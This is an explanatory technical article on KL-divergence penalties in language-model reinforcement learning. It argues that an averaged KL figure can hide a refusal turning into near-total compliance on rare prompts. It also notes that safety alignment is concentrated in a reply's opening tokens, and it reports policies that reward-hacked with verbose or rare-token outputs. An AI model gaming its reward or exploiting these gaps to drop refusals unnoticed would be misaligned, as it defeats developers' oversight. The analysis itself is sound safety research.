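# Why a small KL divergence can hide a large change in behaviour: decisive tokens and heavy-tailed reward error

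## What a KL penalty is and what it is meant to protect

In the reinforcement learning of language models, a KL penalty is an amount that developers subtract from the score that training maximizes. It grows as the model moves away from an earlier, trusted version of itself. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, which Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced in 1951. Developers use the penalty on the assumption that a model that stays statistically close to the earlier version will behave much like it. This assumption can fail because the measure averages over everything a model writes, and a few words in a response can matter far more than the rest.

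### Policy, reward and reference

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the prompt and everything written so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a program draws the next token from that distribution. Reinforcement learning calls such a rule for choosing actions a policy, written $\pi$. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives the probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$:

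$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Training samples responses from the policy, scores them, and shifts probability toward those that scored well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, a second network that developers fit to people's judgements of which response is better. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program computes the score, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or running tests on code.

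The reward score is a stand-in for what the designers want. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes this as $U = V + X$, where $U$ is the proxy reward that training maximizes, $V$ is the true utility and $X$ is the reward error. Training on $U$ rewards an increase in $X$ as much as an equal increase in $V$. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives examples of policies that raised their scores by increasing $X$. Some wrote verbose, confident-sounding answers that scored well without being more helpful, and others repeated rare tokens that happened to raise the score.

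The reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the fixed model from which developers measure drift. It is usually a frozen copy of the model at the start of training, as *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes. In RLHF, this model has often already learned to imitate good example responses, so it answers in a sensible form and declines some requests.

### KL divergence in a two-outcome case

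The KL divergence of the policy from the reference, for a given prompt, is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_{y}\pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The fraction, called the density ratio, is how many times more likely the output has become. The divergence is the average of this ratio's logarithm over outputs that the trained policy produces. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

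Suppose a prompt has only two possible replies, yes and no. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and training raises yes to 0.9. The density ratios are then 1.8 for yes and 0.2 for no, and their natural logarithms are 0.588 and −1.609. The divergence is 0.9 × 0.588 − 0.1 × 1.609, or about 0.37 nats. The term for no is negative because training made that reply less likely, but the total is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

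Averaging over the reference's outputs instead gives 0.51 nats for the same pair, so KL divergence depends on direction and is not a distance in the ordinary sense. The usual penalty averages over the trained policy's outputs, so it is large when the policy often produces outputs the reference rarely produces. It would be infinite if the policy could produce an output with zero probability under the reference, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the penalty rules such outputs out. This offers limited protection for a language model, because the usual output layer gives every token some probability, however small.

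### The penalized objective

Training with a KL penalty maximizes

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The penalty coefficient $\beta$ has units of reward per nat. A change in the policy raises the penalised objective when it adds more than $\beta$ of expected reward for each extra nat of KL divergence.

The best policy has an exact form. Following the derivation in Lambert, define for each prompt

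$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{U(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{U(x,y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives $U=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective leaves

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second reaches its best value, zero, when $\pi=\pi^*$. So the optimal policy multiplies each output's reference probability by $e^{U/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier, by setting the derivative with respect to each output's probability to zero.

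In the yes-or-no case, suppose yes earns a reward of 1 and no earns 0. With $\beta=1$, the odds of yes grow by a factor of $e$, and its probability becomes 73%. With $\beta=0.455$, the factor is 9 and the probability is 90%, which is the policy in the example above. With $\beta=0.1$, the factor is about 22,000, and the probability of no is close to zero.

This formula depends only on the proxy reward $U$ and the reference probability, not on $V$. Two outputs with equal $U$ therefore keep the relative odds they had under the reference, even if one is harmless and the other dangerous. The formula describes the optimum that training moves towards. Computing it exactly would mean listing every possible response, so real training samples responses, scores them and adjusts the model slightly, and it usually stops well short of the optimum.

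### From tokens to whole responses

A response may run to thousands of tokens, and the penalty on the whole is a sum over its parts. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the log density ratio of a response is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens. For any fixed beginning of a response, averaging the log ratio over the next token gives the KL divergence at that position. Hence the chain rule:

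$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

The expectation is over partial responses sampled from the trained policy. Papers use both forms of the penalty. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) states it for whole trajectories, while *Advantage Matching* (2026) sums the log ratios of single tokens. Training code estimates the KL divergence from samples, and *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) found that the choice of estimator can change the result.

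The KL penalty depends on the total divergence over a response, regardless of how that total is spread across tokens. If the model's next-token distribution diverges from the reference by 0.001 nats at each of 1,000 positions, the total is one nat. The total, and therefore the penalty, is the same if the distributions match exactly at 999 positions and diverge by one nat at the remaining one.

### Penalties, budgets and step limits

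A KL penalty subtracts a fixed amount of reward, $\beta$, for each nat of divergence, but doesn't limit the total. A hard budget sets a maximum number of nats and lets the policy earn as much reward as it can within that limit. The two are closely related, since the optimal policy for any $\beta$ also earns the most reward possible at its own level of divergence. They differ when rewards can grow very large, because a large enough reward can outweigh any penalty but can't raise a fixed limit. Kwa and colleagues point out that many developers adjust $\beta$ during training to keep the divergence near a target, which turns the penalty into something like a budget.

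KL divergence is also used to limit how much a policy changes in each update, as in TRPO and PPO. *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes this use from penalties toward a baseline policy. The limit is meant to keep optimization stable, since data sampled from the old policy becomes less reliable for training as the new policy moves away from it. *ReNCE* (2026), a method for training reasoning, starts with a coefficient of 0.001 and adjusts it to target a divergence of 0.01 nats from the old policy. Such limits don't restrict the total change, because the comparison point moves with the policy and many small changes can add up to a large one.

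Some recipes keep a reference but occasionally replace it with the current policy. If training converges, resets the reference and converges again, the second round multiplies the policy by $e^{U/\beta}$ a second time. After $k$ rounds, the result is the optimum for a coefficient of $\beta/k$ against the original model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) used this equivalence to compare resets with a fixed reference whose coefficient shrank on the matching schedule. Resets worked better, which the paper attributes to keeping each round near outputs on which the reward model had performed well in the previous round. However, a penalty with resets limits movement away from the original model much less than its coefficient suggests.

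### What developers hope to protect

One purpose of the KL penalty is to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. The reward model learned from human judgements of a particular range of responses, mostly ones that resemble the reference model's own, and far outside that range its scores are extrapolations. Kwa and colleagues say the penalty's main purpose in RLHF is to limit the consequences of reward-modelling errors. They cite experiments by Gao and colleagues in which performance on the true objective began to fall once the divergence had grown too large. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same reason for adding the penalty.

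The penalty's other purpose is to preserve what the reference model already does well. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which describes a model for catalytic materials, retains the penalty to prevent "language degradation, format drift" and exploitative outputs. Refusing harmful requests is another behaviour to preserve. A reward for correct mathematics has no term for refusals, so if training on it weakens them, only the penalty discourages that change, and only to the extent that the change shows up on the training prompts.

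Some evidence suggests that models with low divergence retain more of their performance on earlier tasks. Lambert reports work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which the divergence between the initial and trained policies, measured on the new task's prompts, predicted the drop in performance on earlier tasks with an R² of 0.96. They put the initial policy first in the divergence, whereas the usual penalty puts the trained policy first. Their result also concerns performance on earlier tasks in general, so a rare, specific behaviour such as refusal could disappear despite the close fit.

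### Who still uses the penalty

Developers generally keep the KL penalty when rewards are learned, but many drop it when rewards are verifiable. Lambert writes that most RLHF implementations, as of 2026, include a KL penalty toward a reference model. He also lists several recipes for reasoning models that dropped it, including Magistral and Skywork OR-1, as training runs grew longer and rewards became harder to exploit. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) adds DAPO, a widely copied algorithm for training reasoning. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open model, calls removing the term "a common practice" and states that doing so led to neither over-optimization nor instability. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) instead dropped the penalty because two models would not fit in the memory of a two-GPU machine.

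Where the penalty is still used, it is often weak. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a coefficient of 0.001 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone. The run lasted 10,400 steps, but DeepSeek replaced the reference model every 400 steps, so the penalty never covered more than 400 steps of drift. The first reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1 itself used the same two settings. A later stage included learned preference rewards, which DeepSeek used only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps because longer exposure risked reward hacking, so it evidently did not rely on the penalty to prevent that.

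*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps a KL penalty toward the reference model but varies its strength by domain, and reports that for mathematics a weak penalty or none can work better. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training specialist models with similar settings, then replacing the final mixed reinforcement learning stage with distillation, in which a single model minimizes its KL divergence from more than ten specialist teachers. Here KL divergence is the training objective, and it draws the model toward the specialists instead of holding it near its starting point. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) follows the same sequence with no new algorithm.

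Larger coefficients appear mainly in research experiments. *A Comedy of Estimators* used 0.1 in one comparison. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) used 0.04 for a baseline in small models trained from scratch, and found that training collapsed without the KL term when reward came only at the end. That term compared the policy with a recent snapshot of itself, so the finding is better evidence for limiting the size of each update than for keeping the policy close to a fixed reference.

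In the idealized formula, a KL coefficient of 0.001 barely restrains the model, because a reward difference of 1 would multiply the odds between two answers by $e^{1000}$. DeepSeek's algorithm rescales rewards, so the actual factor would differ, but no plausible rescaling makes it small. If models trained this way stay near their reference, the cause must mostly be small steps and limited training rather than the penalty. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) reports a result consistent with this, in which DAPO training with no KL penalty left most of a model's token distributions almost unchanged.

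The case for dropping the penalty also answers only one of the two concerns behind it. A reliable checker removes much of the worry about reward error, but it does not protect refusals or other habits that it does not test. Whether those survive depends on how far behaviour can move while the divergence stays low. A developer who sets a coefficient or a cap therefore needs to know how much a model's behaviour can change within a given number of nats.

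## What it costs to change one decision

A response either refuses a request or complies with it, however many words it contains. Suppose that on some prompt the reference policy complies with probability $p$, and that training raises this probability to $q$. The least KL divergence at which any policy can do so is

$$d(q\,\|\,p)=q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

This is the divergence between two coins, one landing heads with probability $q$ and the other with probability $p$. With $p=0.5$ and $q=0.9$ it gives the 0.37 nats of the yes-or-no case. The formula remains exact for a language model, which has vastly more than two possible responses. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, derives it for RLVR, where the event is a correct answer. It applies equally to any other property that a response either has or lacks. Figures below without a named source are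 original calculations from this formula.

### Why no policy can do it for less

Sort all possible responses into two groups, $E$ for those that comply and $R$ for the rest. A response $y$ in $E$ has probability $q\,\pi(y\mid E)$ under the trained policy and $p\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid E)$ under the reference, where $\pi(y\mid E)$ is its share of the group. The logarithm of its density ratio is therefore $\ln(q/p)$ plus the logarithm of the ratio of the two shares. The same split works for $R$. Averaging over the trained policy's outputs gives

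$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=d(q\,\|\,p)+q\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid E)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid E)\big)+(1-q)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid R)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid R)\big)$$

The first term depends only on how often the model complies. The other two measure how far training changed the mix of responses inside each group, and since they are KL divergences, they cannot be negative. So the total is at least $d(q\,\|\,p)$. This is a case of the data processing inequality, the theorem that discarding detail about an outcome (here, everything except whether the model complied) never increases the divergence between two distributions. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, use the theorem to get the same lower bound on the KL divergence needed to make a correct solution more likely.

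The total equals the bound when the other two terms are zero. This happens when the policy multiplies the reference probability of every complying response by $q/p$ and of every other response by $(1-q)/(1-p)$. If compliance goes from 1% to 50%, each complying response becomes 50 times likelier and each refusal about half as likely. When the new model complies, its responses follow the same distribution as the reference's rare complying responses. Dymetman proves that, for any target rate, this reweighted policy has the smallest KL divergence from the reference. It is also the optimum of the penalized objective when the reward takes only two values.

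A simple program can carry out the reweighting without any training. It draws $n$ responses from the reference and returns one that complies, if any do, breaking ties at random. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, work through the smallest example, with two outcomes that are equally likely under the reference. The preferred outcome then has probability $1-2^{-n}$, and the divergence approaches $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, from below as $n$ grows.

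A language model has to do the reweighting one token at a time. Let $c_t$ be the chance, under the reference, that a response beginning with the first $t$ tokens will end up complying, and let

$$w_t=\frac{q}{p}\,c_t+\frac{1-q}{1-p}\,(1-c_t)$$

The reweighted policy multiplies the reference probability of token $t$ by $w_t/w_{t-1}$. Suppose the reference opens every refusal with an apology and every compliant answer with "Sure", so the first token determines which kind of answer follows. Then $c_t$ is 0 or 1 from that token on, $w_t$ stops changing, and every later next-token distribution is the same as the reference's. The model can therefore reach the theoretical minimum by changing only the first next-token distribution.

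When the event depends on the whole response, the model would have to track $c_t$ throughout, and a real network may fail to do so. Dymetman shows this in a toy model that writes sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three. A sequence is rewarded if its first and last tokens match, which happens about 35% of the time under the reference. Each token of the trained policy could depend only on the token before it, so the policy could not in general match the third token to the first. At $\beta=0.1$, it put 97% of its probability on one of the nine rewarded sequences. Reweighting the reference would have made success certain with a KL divergence of about 1.05 nats. Always producing one particular sequence would require about 3.3 nats if all 27 were equally likely under the reference, which was only mildly uneven in the experiment. Even a policy class that could represent the ideal solution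 collapsed in this way when $\beta$ was small and training started from the reference. So $d(q\,\|\,p)$ is a lower bound, and training may lead to several times as much KL divergence for the same change.

### From one in a million to 99%

Take a reference that refuses a dangerous request almost always and complies one time in a million. Raising compliance to 99% costs

$$0.99\,\ln\frac{0.99}{10^{-6}}+0.01\,\ln\frac{0.01}{1-10^{-6}}\approx 13.67-0.05\approx 13.6\ \text{nats}$$

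Raising compliance to 100% requires only slightly more KL divergence. Setting $q=1$ in the formula leaves $-\ln p$, which is 13.8 nats here, and Dymetman identifies this as the upper bound on the smallest divergence needed. The bound grows logarithmically as compliance becomes rarer, so if better refusal training cut compliance from one in a million to one in a billion, the bound would rise from 13.8 to 20.7 nats.

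The KL divergence needed to promote a group of responses depends on the group's total probability under the reference model, so a broad group needs much less than a single text. Kwa and colleagues searched for token sequences that a reward model scored highly, and found one to which the reference model, Llama 2-chat, gave a log-probability of about −1,340. Producing that exact sequence 1% of the time would require a divergence of 13.35 nats. Nearly the same divergence takes the model in the example from almost never complying to almost always complying, because compliance covers many wordings whose probabilities add up.

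Developers seldom know $p$. If a model refuses a thousand times in a row, its compliance rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence, for which the ceiling is 5.8 nats. A developer would need millions of samples on the same kind of prompt to establish a rate near one in a million.

The same formula can support a more reassuring conclusion. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, asks when a business can reverse a commercial model's usual recommendation if the vendor's training keeps the model within a fixed divergence from its default behaviour. Bringing the favoured option down to even odds takes 0.51 nats if the model normally picks it 90% of the time, 1.61 nats at 99% and 2.76 nats at 99.9%. Park concludes that a strong default is effectively irreversible when the allowed divergence is small. By the same calculation, bringing the refusal in the example down to even odds takes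 6.2 nats. The conclusion holds when the limit applies to each situation separately and the question is which option the model usually picks. But a developer worried about dangerous compliance cares about rates far below one half, and training code usually reports divergence averaged over many prompts.

### Averages over prompts and tokens

The theory treats each prompt separately, but Beirami and colleagues note that in practice training can only optimize an average over a set of prompts. Suppose the dangerous request makes up one prompt in a thousand and the model's behaviour on all the others stays the same. Averaged over all prompts, the 13.6 nats become 0.0136 nats per response. If responses are 1,000 tokens long and the code also averages over tokens, the reported figure is about 0.000014 nats per token. Whichever average is reported, the model complies with 99% of the dangerous requests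 after training.

A number that small is easy to miss among ordinary changes. If training also shifts the tone and format of the other responses by 0.1 nats each, the disappearance of the refusals raises the average from 0.1 to about 0.114. When one token decides the outcome, averaging over tokens makes the change even harder to see. The token-level measurements in *Sparse but Critical* show that real training spreads divergence very unevenly.

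No formula can recover the largest divergence in any one context from the average across contexts. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* with an example in which one context has a divergence of 1 nat and all others have zero. If that context occurs with probability $\rho$, the average divergence is $\rho$. As $\rho$ approaches zero, so does the average, but the divergence in that context remains 1 nat. Li and colleagues compare the policy being trained with the policy that generated the training data, whereas a KL penalty compares it with a fixed reference, but the arithmetic is the same.

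Published divergences are hard to interpret for this reason. Rao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics, using solutions selected from $N$ attempts at each problem. On a benchmark of 500 problems, they measured a divergence from the reference model of 0.0031 for $N=2$ and 0.0071 for $N=16$. If a model solves a problem once in 16 tries, however, raising its success rate on that problem to 90% requires a divergence of at least 2.2 nats, about 300 times the larger figure. Both numbers can be right because the benchmark average includes problems on which the model hardly changed. Rao and colleagues also do not say whether they averaged per token or per response. If 0.0071 is per token, a 500-token solution has a divergence of about 3.6 nats, and if it is per response, the model barely changed on most problems.

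Averaging divergence over prompts weakens a cap more than it weakens a penalty. A cap on the average lets a policy diverge a lot on a few unusual prompts if it diverges little on ordinary ones. Under a penalty, a prompt that comes up one time in a thousand contributes a thousandth of its divergence to the average, but also a thousandth of its reward. Whether a change on that prompt improves the objective therefore doesn't depend on how common the prompt is, provided that the code averages reward and divergence in the same way.

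### What a budget guarantees

The formula also gives the highest compliance rate that any policy can reach if its KL divergence on a prompt is at most $B$ nats. This rate is the $q$ above $p$ at which $d(q\,\|\,p)=B$. The equation has no closed-form solution, but it is easy to solve numerically.

| KL budget on the prompt | Reference complies 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
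| 0.01 nats | 0.82% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| 0.1 nats | 3.7% | 1.2% | 0.68% |
| 1 nat | 22% | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| 10 nats | 100% | 76% | 52% |

If a model complies with a dangerous request one time in a million, a KL limit of 10 nats allows that rate to rise to about 76%. Even a limit of 0.01 nats allows it to rise to 0.16%, a 1,600-fold increase. Over a million such requests, the expected number of dangerous answers would go from one to about 1,600.

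Making the event rarer under the reference helps less than one might expect. Going from one in a thousand to one in a billion makes compliance a million times rarer at the start, but lowers the rate that 1 nat allows only from 22% to 5.9%. The reason is that $p$ enters through its logarithm. Rewriting the formula and dropping a term that is never negative gives a simple upper limit:

$$q\le\frac{B+\ln 2}{\ln(1/p)}$$

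For $B=10$ and $p$ one in a million the limit is 77%, close to the exact answer. It is loose for small budgets.

In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) write that KL regularization ensures that very bad outcomes which are unlikely under the base policy "remain very unlikely". They are explaining the method's appeal there, and later show how it can fail. The statement is true only if the KL limit is small enough. With a limit of 1 nat, an event with a one-in-a-million chance under the base policy can happen almost one time in ten. With a limit of 0.01 nats, its chance stays below one in 500, and whether that is rare enough depends on the harm and on how many people make the request. To guarantee that the chance rises no more than tenfold, to one in 100,000, the limit would have to be about 0.000014 nats per response on that prompt. A limit that tight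 on every prompt would leave almost no room for useful training.

How far compliance can rise also depends on whether the KL limit applies to each prompt or to the average across prompts. If no single prompt may exceed 0.01 nats, compliance stays at or below 0.16%. If the average is limited to 0.01 nats and the dangerous request makes up one prompt in a thousand, a policy that doesn't change on the other prompts can diverge by 10 nats on that request, and compliance can reach 76%.

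### When a penalty stops holding

A penalty has no fixed budget, so what it prevents depends on how much reward the change brings. Suppose that complying earns $r$ more than refusing, and that responses within each group earn the same. As in the yes-or-no case, the optimal policy then multiplies the odds by $e^{r/\beta}$:

$$\frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{p}{1-p}\,e^{r/\beta}$$

For a rare event, the odds under the optimal policy are even when $p$, the event's probability under the reference, is close to $e^{-r/\beta}$. The event stays uncommon under the optimal policy if $p$ is much smaller than this, and becomes very likely if $p$ is much larger.

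The change from one regime to the other is abrupt. With $r=1$ and a reference compliance rate of one in a million, the optimal policy complies about 2% of the time at $\beta=0.1$, 50% at $\beta=0.072$, and about 99.8% at $\beta=0.05$. Making compliance certain takes 13.8 nats of KL divergence, which carries a penalty of 1.38 units of reward at $\beta=0.1$ and 0.69 at $\beta=0.05$. The gain is 1 unit, so the full change is worth making only at the lower coefficient. Even at $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy complies about 22,000 times as often as the reference.

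The reward in this example never exceeds 1, so bounding the reward does not prevent the switch. A test suite that gives 1 to working code and 0 to everything else, including refusals, creates this gap on any coding prompt that the reference usually refuses. The switch depends on how $r/\beta$ compares with $\ln(1/p)$. Rewards with no practical upper limit cause further problems.

The same coefficient can therefore strongly restrain one behaviour and barely restrain another. Dymetman calculates the $\beta$ at which the optimal policy gives correct answers 90% of the time. This $\beta$ is 0.23 if the reference is right 10% of the time and 0.45 if it is right half the time. Dymetman suggests that developers choose a target success rate and calculate the coefficient from it, which requires estimating the reference's success rate. For the refusal, the same calculation gives $\beta=0.054$ for 99%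 compliance. A developer could also use it to find the smallest coefficient that keeps a bad behaviour below a chosen rate, but only if that behaviour's reward and reference probability are both known.

Some training algorithms widen the reward gap on their own. GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, compares each response with others to the same prompt and divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, shows that with rewards of 0 and 1 the effective gap is

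$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{s(1-s)+\varepsilon}}$$

where $s$ is the current success rate on the prompt and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The gap is smallest, at about 2, when the policy succeeds half the time, and it grows as success becomes rarer or more common. Even at its smallest, it makes a coefficient of 0.1 act like 0.05. A penalty that would have held compliance near 2% now allows 99.8%. When success is rare the effect is greater: if one response in a group of 16 succeeds, the gap is about 4.

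These rates are for the optimal policy, and training can stop far short of it. Mroueh trained a half-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics with GRPO and $\beta=0.1$. With an effective gap of at least 2, the optimal policy should almost always succeed on any question whose reference success rate is well above $e^{-20}$, or two in a billion. The model's average success rate on test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. Differences between the test and training questions may explain some of the shortfall, but the KL penalty can hardly explain it. Limited training and sampling errors, which Mroueh also discusses, are more likely causes.

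### What sampling can find

Training of this kind can directly reinforce only what it samples. If the policy complies with probability $p$ and the run draws $N$ responses to the relevant prompts, the expected number of complying responses is $Np$. A behaviour that turns up about once therefore has a probability near $1/N$, and making it certain adds at most about $\ln N$ nats of KL divergence. For 100 million responses, that is 18.4 nats. Rao and colleagues give the KL divergence for raising such a behaviour to a rate $\eta$ as about $\eta\ln N-H(\eta)$, where $H(\eta)=-\eta\ln\eta-(1-\eta)\ln(1-\eta)$ is at most 0.69 nats.

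Under a KL limit of 20 nats per response, a policy could still produce with certainty nearly any behaviour that a run could find in 100 million draws from the reference. Allowing for ten times as many draws adds only 2.3 nats to the KL divergence needed.

The estimate is rough because a rare behaviour can appear by chance. A behaviour with probability $1/(100N)$ has about a 1% chance of appearing in $N$ draws, and making it certain would require a KL divergence of $\ln N + 4.6$ nats. A model has many possible rare behaviours, so some with probability below $1/N$ will probably appear in a long run.

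Only responses to the relevant prompts count towards $N$. If the dangerous request is one prompt in a thousand, a run of 100 million responses includes 100,000 replies to it. If the model complies one time in a million, the chance that any of those replies complies is about 10%. At a low enough $\beta$, the optimal policy would almost always comply, but this run would most likely never reward compliance. The shortage of samples protects the refusal, and a larger run would remove that protection even with the same penalty.

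In Mroueh's analysis, a success rate of exactly zero under the reference stays at zero. That exact case does not arise in a language model, but the experiment came close to it with questions on which the reference failed all 50 attempts. The success rate on those questions changed little during training.

The limit of $\ln N$ applies to what a run can find from its starting policy, but the policy changes during training. Suppose a harmful behaviour takes two steps, each with a probability of one in a million under the reference. The probability of both is one in a trillion, so 100 million samples would almost certainly miss the behaviour. But if the first step is rewarded by itself, training can make it common, and the second then appears about once in a million responses. Making both steps certain requires a KL divergence of 27.6 nats, well above the limit of 18.4 nats for 100 million samples.

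## Where the divergence falls in trained models

The same total KL divergence can be concentrated in a single token or spread over thousands. Researchers measure where it falls by running a trained model and the model it started from over the same text and comparing their next-token distributions at every position. Most of the difference from safety training is in the first few words of the response, while the difference from training on mathematics is scattered throughout the response, with most positions hardly changing.

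### The opening of a refusal

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the chat versions of two small models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, with their base versions, which were trained only to predict text. They took the 330 harmful instructions in HEx-PHI, which cover 11 categories, and paired each with a harmful answer written by another model. They then computed the KL divergence of the chat model from the base model at every position in each answer. In both cases, the divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than later on. They concluded that most of the KL divergence produced by safety training was in the opening words.

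The chat models' refusals had very uniform openings. Llama's began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the instructions, and Gemma's with "I am unable" on 96.7%. The researchers then made the base models start their replies with a phrase of this kind and continue freely. Starting with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the Llama base model's rate of harmful answers, as judged by GPT-4, from 68.6% to 2.1%, and the Gemma base model's from 85.4% to 1.0%. "I apologize" alone left about 14% of answers harmful in both models. In ordinary writing, compliance rarely follows a refusal, and the base models had already learned this pattern.

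A change of this kind requires little divergence. The Llama base model already avoided harm 31.4% of the time. By the formula for changing a decision, making the model always avoid harm would require about 1.2 nats per response if that rate were the same for every instruction, and somewhat more if the rate varied.

*Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same uniformity with 50 requests from another benchmark. Every refusal by Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I", and 96% began with "I cannot fulfill".

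The divergence curve needs careful interpretation because it was measured on harmful answers that the chat models would almost never have written. Positions that a model never reaches add nothing to its KL penalty, however much the distributions differ there. The curve does show that once a chat model has begun to comply, it will continue much as the base model would.

Qi and colleagues also measured a divergence closer to the one a KL penalty would penalise. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat until most of its refusals disappeared, then measured its divergence from the original chat model on responses written by the fine-tuned model. The divergence was again much larger at early token positions than at later ones. Six training steps raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%.

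Divergence can peak early even without any training. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, compared Qwen3-0.6B with a copy instructed to behave safely. On responses that the model wrote without the instruction for 500 harmful examples, a symmetric version of KL divergence peaked within the first 10 tokens and faded after about the 30th. It was especially high at words that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure", "Here" and "Certainly", even after the researchers allowed for the words' early position.

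This result is relevant to why safety training is so shallow. Gu and colleagues partly attribute the shallowness to KL penalties, which they think push training to adjust only the first few tokens. But the peak in Qwen3-0.6B appeared without a penalty. Teaching a model to recover from a harmful opening would also add almost nothing to the penalty, since the model rarely produces such an opening. Qi and colleagues offer a more convincing explanation. Reinforcement learning scores only what the model writes, so a model that always opens with a refusal gets no training in recovering from a harmful opening. Human-written examples don't teach this either, because people don't naturally write answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals.

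### Scattered changes in mathematical reasoning

*Sparse but Critical*, by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, examines RLVR on mathematics. The team compared a base model, Qwen2.5-32B, with two models trained from it, one with DAPO and the other (SimpleRL) with GRPO. Each trained model wrote 32 solutions to every problem in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school competition. The team then computed the base and trained models' next-token distributions at each position in those solutions.

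They measured the difference with Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two:

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{base}}\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{RL}}\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(\pi_{\text{base}}+\pi_{\text{RL}})$$

Unlike KL divergence, Jensen–Shannon divergence is the same in both directions and cannot exceed $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats. It was close to zero at more than 83% of positions in the DAPO model's solutions and more than 98% in SimpleRL's.

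The main figures compare only the likeliest tokens that together make up 70% of the probability at each position. If both models give the same token more than 70%, they count as identical there, even if the token's probability rises from 75% to 99%, a KL divergence of at least 0.24 nats. The team found similar sparsity with other cut-offs and with estimates of the full distributions, so the cut-off does not explain the pattern. Even a full comparison may not reveal a rare but dangerous token, because a rise from one in a million to one in a thousand adds only about 0.006 nats.

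On average, divergence was highest near the start of a solution, fell through the middle and rose slightly towards the end. The team links the early peak to the choice of approach and the late rise to formatting the answer and stopping. Within individual solutions, divergence was much less regular and could spike at any point. The spikes were not tied to particular words either. "The" was among the most common tokens at high-divergence positions, yet the models hardly differed at most of its occurrences.

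Where the trained and base models differed, training mostly promoted tokens that were already likely under the base model. Among positions with a JS divergence above 0.1, the trained model's top token was in the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. In about 30% of cases it was already the base model's top token. Only about 5% of DAPO's top tokens at these positions had a base probability below 0.01, and almost none of SimpleRL's did. DAPO changed some of the base model's high-confidence predictions, while SimpleRL's changes were more often to low-confidence ones.

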